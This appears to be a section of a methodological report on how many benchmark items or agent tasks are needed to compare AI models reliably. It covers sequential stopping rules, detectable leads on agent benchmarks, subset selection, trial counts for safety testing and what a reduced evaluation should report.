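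Flash-HELM has no formal guarantee against stopping on a lucky result. A tester who compares two equally good models after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% significance test, has about a 14% chance of wrongly declaring a winner. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) solves this with the Pocock boundary, a method from clinical trials. It applies a stricter threshold at every check, about 1.6% for five checks, so that the total risk stays at 5%.

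Arviv and colleagues tried several stopping rules on results from 206 models that handle images and text. The benchmark had about 14,400 examples in six datasets.

| Goal | Share of examples used |
|---|---|
| Estimate a score to within ±3 points | 15% |
| Estimate a score to within ±2 points | 30% |
| Estimate a score to within ±1.5 points | about 50% |
| Decide whether a new model is at least 2 points better | 63% |
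| Rank five of the top 15 models, treating gaps under 2 points as ties | 60% |
| Discard models below 60 points and score the rest to within ±2 | 30% |

When two models were more than 2 points apart, the stopping rule usually ended the test after at most 40% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all the examples. The rule separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, but it could use the whole benchmark when necessary. Its main advantage over a small fixed sample is that the tester can see which comparisons remain undecided. The figures for ranking are somewhat optimistic because Arviv and colleagues didn't fully correct for making many comparisons at once.

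Adding the last 6,400 examples narrowed the interval for a score only slightly, from 2.9 points wide to 2.7. The six datasets count equally in the overall score, and the smallest has only 951 examples, so thousands more from the largest can't remove the uncertainty from the small ones. A benchmark maker should therefore enlarge the smallest datasets first.

### Agent tasks

Stopping early saves little on agent tests, because most are too small to separate similar agents even when run in full. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* gives a simple limit, based on the tasks that only one of two agents solves. If the agents were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that solved any such task. The chance that the same agent solved all of them would be 6.3% with five tasks and 3.1% with six. An agent therefore needs a lead of at least six tasks to pass a 5% significance test.

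The smallest detectable lead between two agents is, at best, six tasks. That is 2 points on a test with 307 tasks, 9 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 12.5 points on the 48 software repair tasks that the paper analyzed, and 46 points if a tester cuts Terminal-Bench 4.0 to 13 tasks. The lead usually has to be larger because the weaker agent solves some tasks that the stronger one fails. Across seven benchmarks, the paper compared each agent on the cost-accuracy frontier (agents whose accuracy no cheaper agent matches) with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the gain in accuracy was statistically unresolved.

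On the 48 repair tasks, the best agent cost $170.78 and a cheaper one cost $34.16. The cheaper agent solved seven fewer tasks, or 14.6 points, but the difference was still unresolved, which doesn't mean the two are equally good. On the best available estimate, the expensive agent costs about $20 for each additional repair. If a failed repair takes an hour of a developer's time, the expensive agent is the better choice on that estimate, although the test can't prove that it is better.

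In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed finished tests to see how soon a partial run would have supported the same conclusions. A share of the tasks counted as enough if it contradicted the full result in at most 5% of cases, left at most 25% of comparisons undecided, and included tasks from every group in roughly the right proportions. The table shows the smallest share that was enough for each size of lead a user might care about.

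| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | over 95% | 55% | 35% |

Testing on a quarter of SWE-bench Verified rarely led to a wrong conclusion, but only because it left 94% of comparisons undecided. Reporting only the error rate would have made the subset look excellent.

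Some of these percentages reflect Huang's strict rule that each group keep at least its proportional share of tasks. If a software project has 20 of 300 tasks, a quarter of the benchmark has to include at least five of them, and a random quarter would fall short about 40% of the time. With a dozen projects, nearly every random draw breaks the rule for at least one of them. When each group could be one task short, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to detect any lead. The results also measure agreement with one finished test, so they don't show how well the conclusions would hold on new tasks.

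Running the cheapest tasks first saves money but can give misleading results. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks took only 11.5% of the cost, but it always missed the required mix of domains and did not show four of the five leads above 5 points. The exact rates mean little because only four agents were compared, but the same problem can affect other benchmarks, since cheap tasks tend to be short and easy and may all come from the same part of the test.

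A buyer who needs only one good agent can use successive halving, in which the tester spends the same amount on every candidate, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats with the rest. In a simulation in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, this method made an acceptable choice among 34 software repair agents 80% of the time, at 6.6% of the cost of testing them all in full. An agent was acceptable if it was affordable and its accuracy wasn't distinguishable from that of the best affordable agent. This standard is lenient on small tests. On two of the seven benchmarks, no pair of agents was distinguishable, so any affordable agent would have passed. The simulation assumed that the tester knew each task's cost in advance, and the method's advantage shrank without that knowledge or when only the very best agent would do.

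Results from other agents can replace a few tasks. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimates an agent's ability as the sum of two numbers, one for its model and one for its scaffold. If the model and scaffold have each been tested in other agents, their sum gives a starting estimate for the new combination, which an adaptive test then refines. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting estimate was as accurate as one based on about ten random tasks, and its advantage had disappeared by about 40 tasks. A full run of 500 tasks costs $350 to $500 according to the paper, so ten tasks cost only $7 to $10. The method would save more on tests with expensive tasks, but it can't help with a completely new model, which is often the one people most want to test.

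Careful selection can help when the tester can run only a few dozen tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, scores on 32 random tasks out of 295 differed from the full score by 6.0 points on average. Balancing the sample by difficulty reduced this error to 5.1 points and the best method reduced it to 4.4, while a method inspired by item response theory (IRT) raised it to 8.1. Because the comparison included only nine models, the safer conclusion is that balancing by difficulty helps.

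### What is enough for four decisions

The number of items depends on the smallest difference that would change the decision. For the first three decisions, the table shows how many random items are needed for a measured difference of that size to pass the usual 5% significance test. This standard is stricter than requiring the better model to score higher in 95% of draws, which takes about 1,350 items for a 2-point lead. The safety figure comes from the rule of three.

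| Decision | What the test has to detect | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a model during training | A 5-point change between saved copies that disagree on 10% of items | about 150 |
| Choosing between two close models | A 2-point lead, with disagreement on 20% of items | about 1,920 |
| Publishing a ranking | A 1-point lead between neighbors, with disagreement on 20% of items | about 7,680 |
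| Judging safety before release | A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for one hazard | about 3,000 clean trials |

Checking a model during training needs the least coverage. Successive versions of the model are similar, so testing them on the same items cancels much of the error that comes from the choice of items, and the developer can check again the next day. About 150 items per skill are enough to notice serious damage. The developer should track several skills separately, because the average can stay level while one skill collapses. It also makes sense to reserve other items for a final check of the chosen version.

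When choosing between two close models, a buyer should first decide how large a lead would justify the difference in price. If a 2-point lead wouldn't, the test can stop once it shows that the gap is smaller than that, and the buyer can take the cheaper model. The items should also match the buyer's work. In the $200 example, a company that mainly wants agents should give agent tasks far more than 5% of the weight, and the rule would then move more of the money to them. *Chapter 3 Stratification*, a text on survey sampling, notes that the best division of a sample for estimating one quantity may be far from the best for another.

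A published ranking needs more coverage because it compares many pairs of models at once. Twenty models form 190 pairs. If all the models were equally good and the publisher tested each pair at the 5% level, about nine or ten pairs would appear different by chance. Few benchmarks have enough items to distinguish neighboring models one point apart, so publishing groups of tied models is more honest than publishing a strict order. Reduced runs are still adequate for placing routine new entries, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends them for this purpose.

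For safety, the rule for the most precise average assigns too few trials to rare failures. A hazard that causes failures in 1 of 1,000 trials has a spread of only 0.03, so the rule would give it about a sixteenth as many trials as an equally weighted group with a spread of 0.5. But the release decision depends on the worst hazard, and rare failures need the most trials to find. Each hazard should therefore have its own minimum number of trials, set by the highest failure rate the developer would accept. With eight hazards and a limit of 1 in 1,000, that means about 24,000 trials in total, with no failures. If the budget covers only 2,400 trials and none fail, the developer can rule out failure rates above 1% for each hazard and should claim no more than that.

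### A compact test or a large pool

Ling and colleagues suggest in their survey that makers of new benchmarks should publish a compact set from the start, instead of a large redundant one that others compress later. Everyone would then run the same items at low cost, and nobody would have to estimate a full score from a partial one. Arviv and colleagues conclude instead that makers can release much larger sets without raising the cost of a typical test, if users can stop when they have enough evidence.

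A large pool is easier to justify when items are cheap to produce. Running 500 questions drawn from a pool of 10,000 costs the same as running a fixed set of 500. The unused questions can then help confirm a surprising result, study one subject in depth or distinguish two models with similar scores. Drawing new questions for each test also makes memorized answers less useful.

The makers of a compact set must also use current models to judge which items are redundant, although newer models may differ on those items. If they delete an item, they can't restore it later without testing the older models again. Ling and colleagues conclude that no compression ratio is safe for all benchmarks, and that compressed sets need updating as models change.

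Their proposal makes more sense for agent tasks, because each task may need its own software, data and grading. A team that can afford to build only 100 tasks has no large pool to draw from and should make those 100 as varied as possible. It can still offer a short version alongside the full one. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) has a fixed set of 40 public tasks, five for each of eight dimensions, that needs 17% of the full set's runs. The short set ranks 25 entries almost as the full set does (Kendall's tau of 0.94), and almost any balanced set of that size would have done about as well. The full set remains the standard for the leaderboard.

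For most question-based benchmarks, the best arrangement is probably a large pool of questions and a recommended small sample drawn from it, balanced by subject. Users get a default that is cheap to run, and the makers don't have to guess which questions will stay useful.

### What to report

Readers can judge a reduced result only if they know what the tester left out and which conclusion the remaining items can support. Huang asks testers to report how large a lead matters, how they chose tasks, their rules for coverage and for reaching a conclusion, and the share of comparisons left undecided. Ling and colleagues say testers should separately report the number of items, model calls, judge calls and human reviews, as well as the elapsed time, because a method can reduce one and increase another. They also want the prompts, judges and agent software to stay the same as in the full test,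 so that nobody mistakes the effect of a new setting for the effect of a smaller sample.

Together with the risks in earlier sections, this suggests that a report on a reduced benchmark should state:

- which result the subset is meant to reproduce, and for what decision
- how many items it has in each group, and how the tester chose and weighted them
- which source models the method used, how old they are, and whether the new model scores above all of them
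- the error on models that played no part in building the subset, including the worst case and the direction of the errors
- the uncertainty of every score it reports, including scores for single skills
- the smallest lead it can detect, and which comparisons remain undecided
- how many versions of the model the developer tried on the same items, and whether the items are public
- when the tester looked at the results and what rule ended the test
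- the full cost, including the cost of building the subset.

For 400 random MMLU questions, a tester could report that a score of 75% has a 95% interval of about ±4 points, and that if two models disagree on 20% of the questions, a lead of less than about 4.4 points is too small to show which is better. The tester should also state that the sample has about seven questions per subject, so a single subject's score has a standard error of about 16 points and isn't worth publishing.
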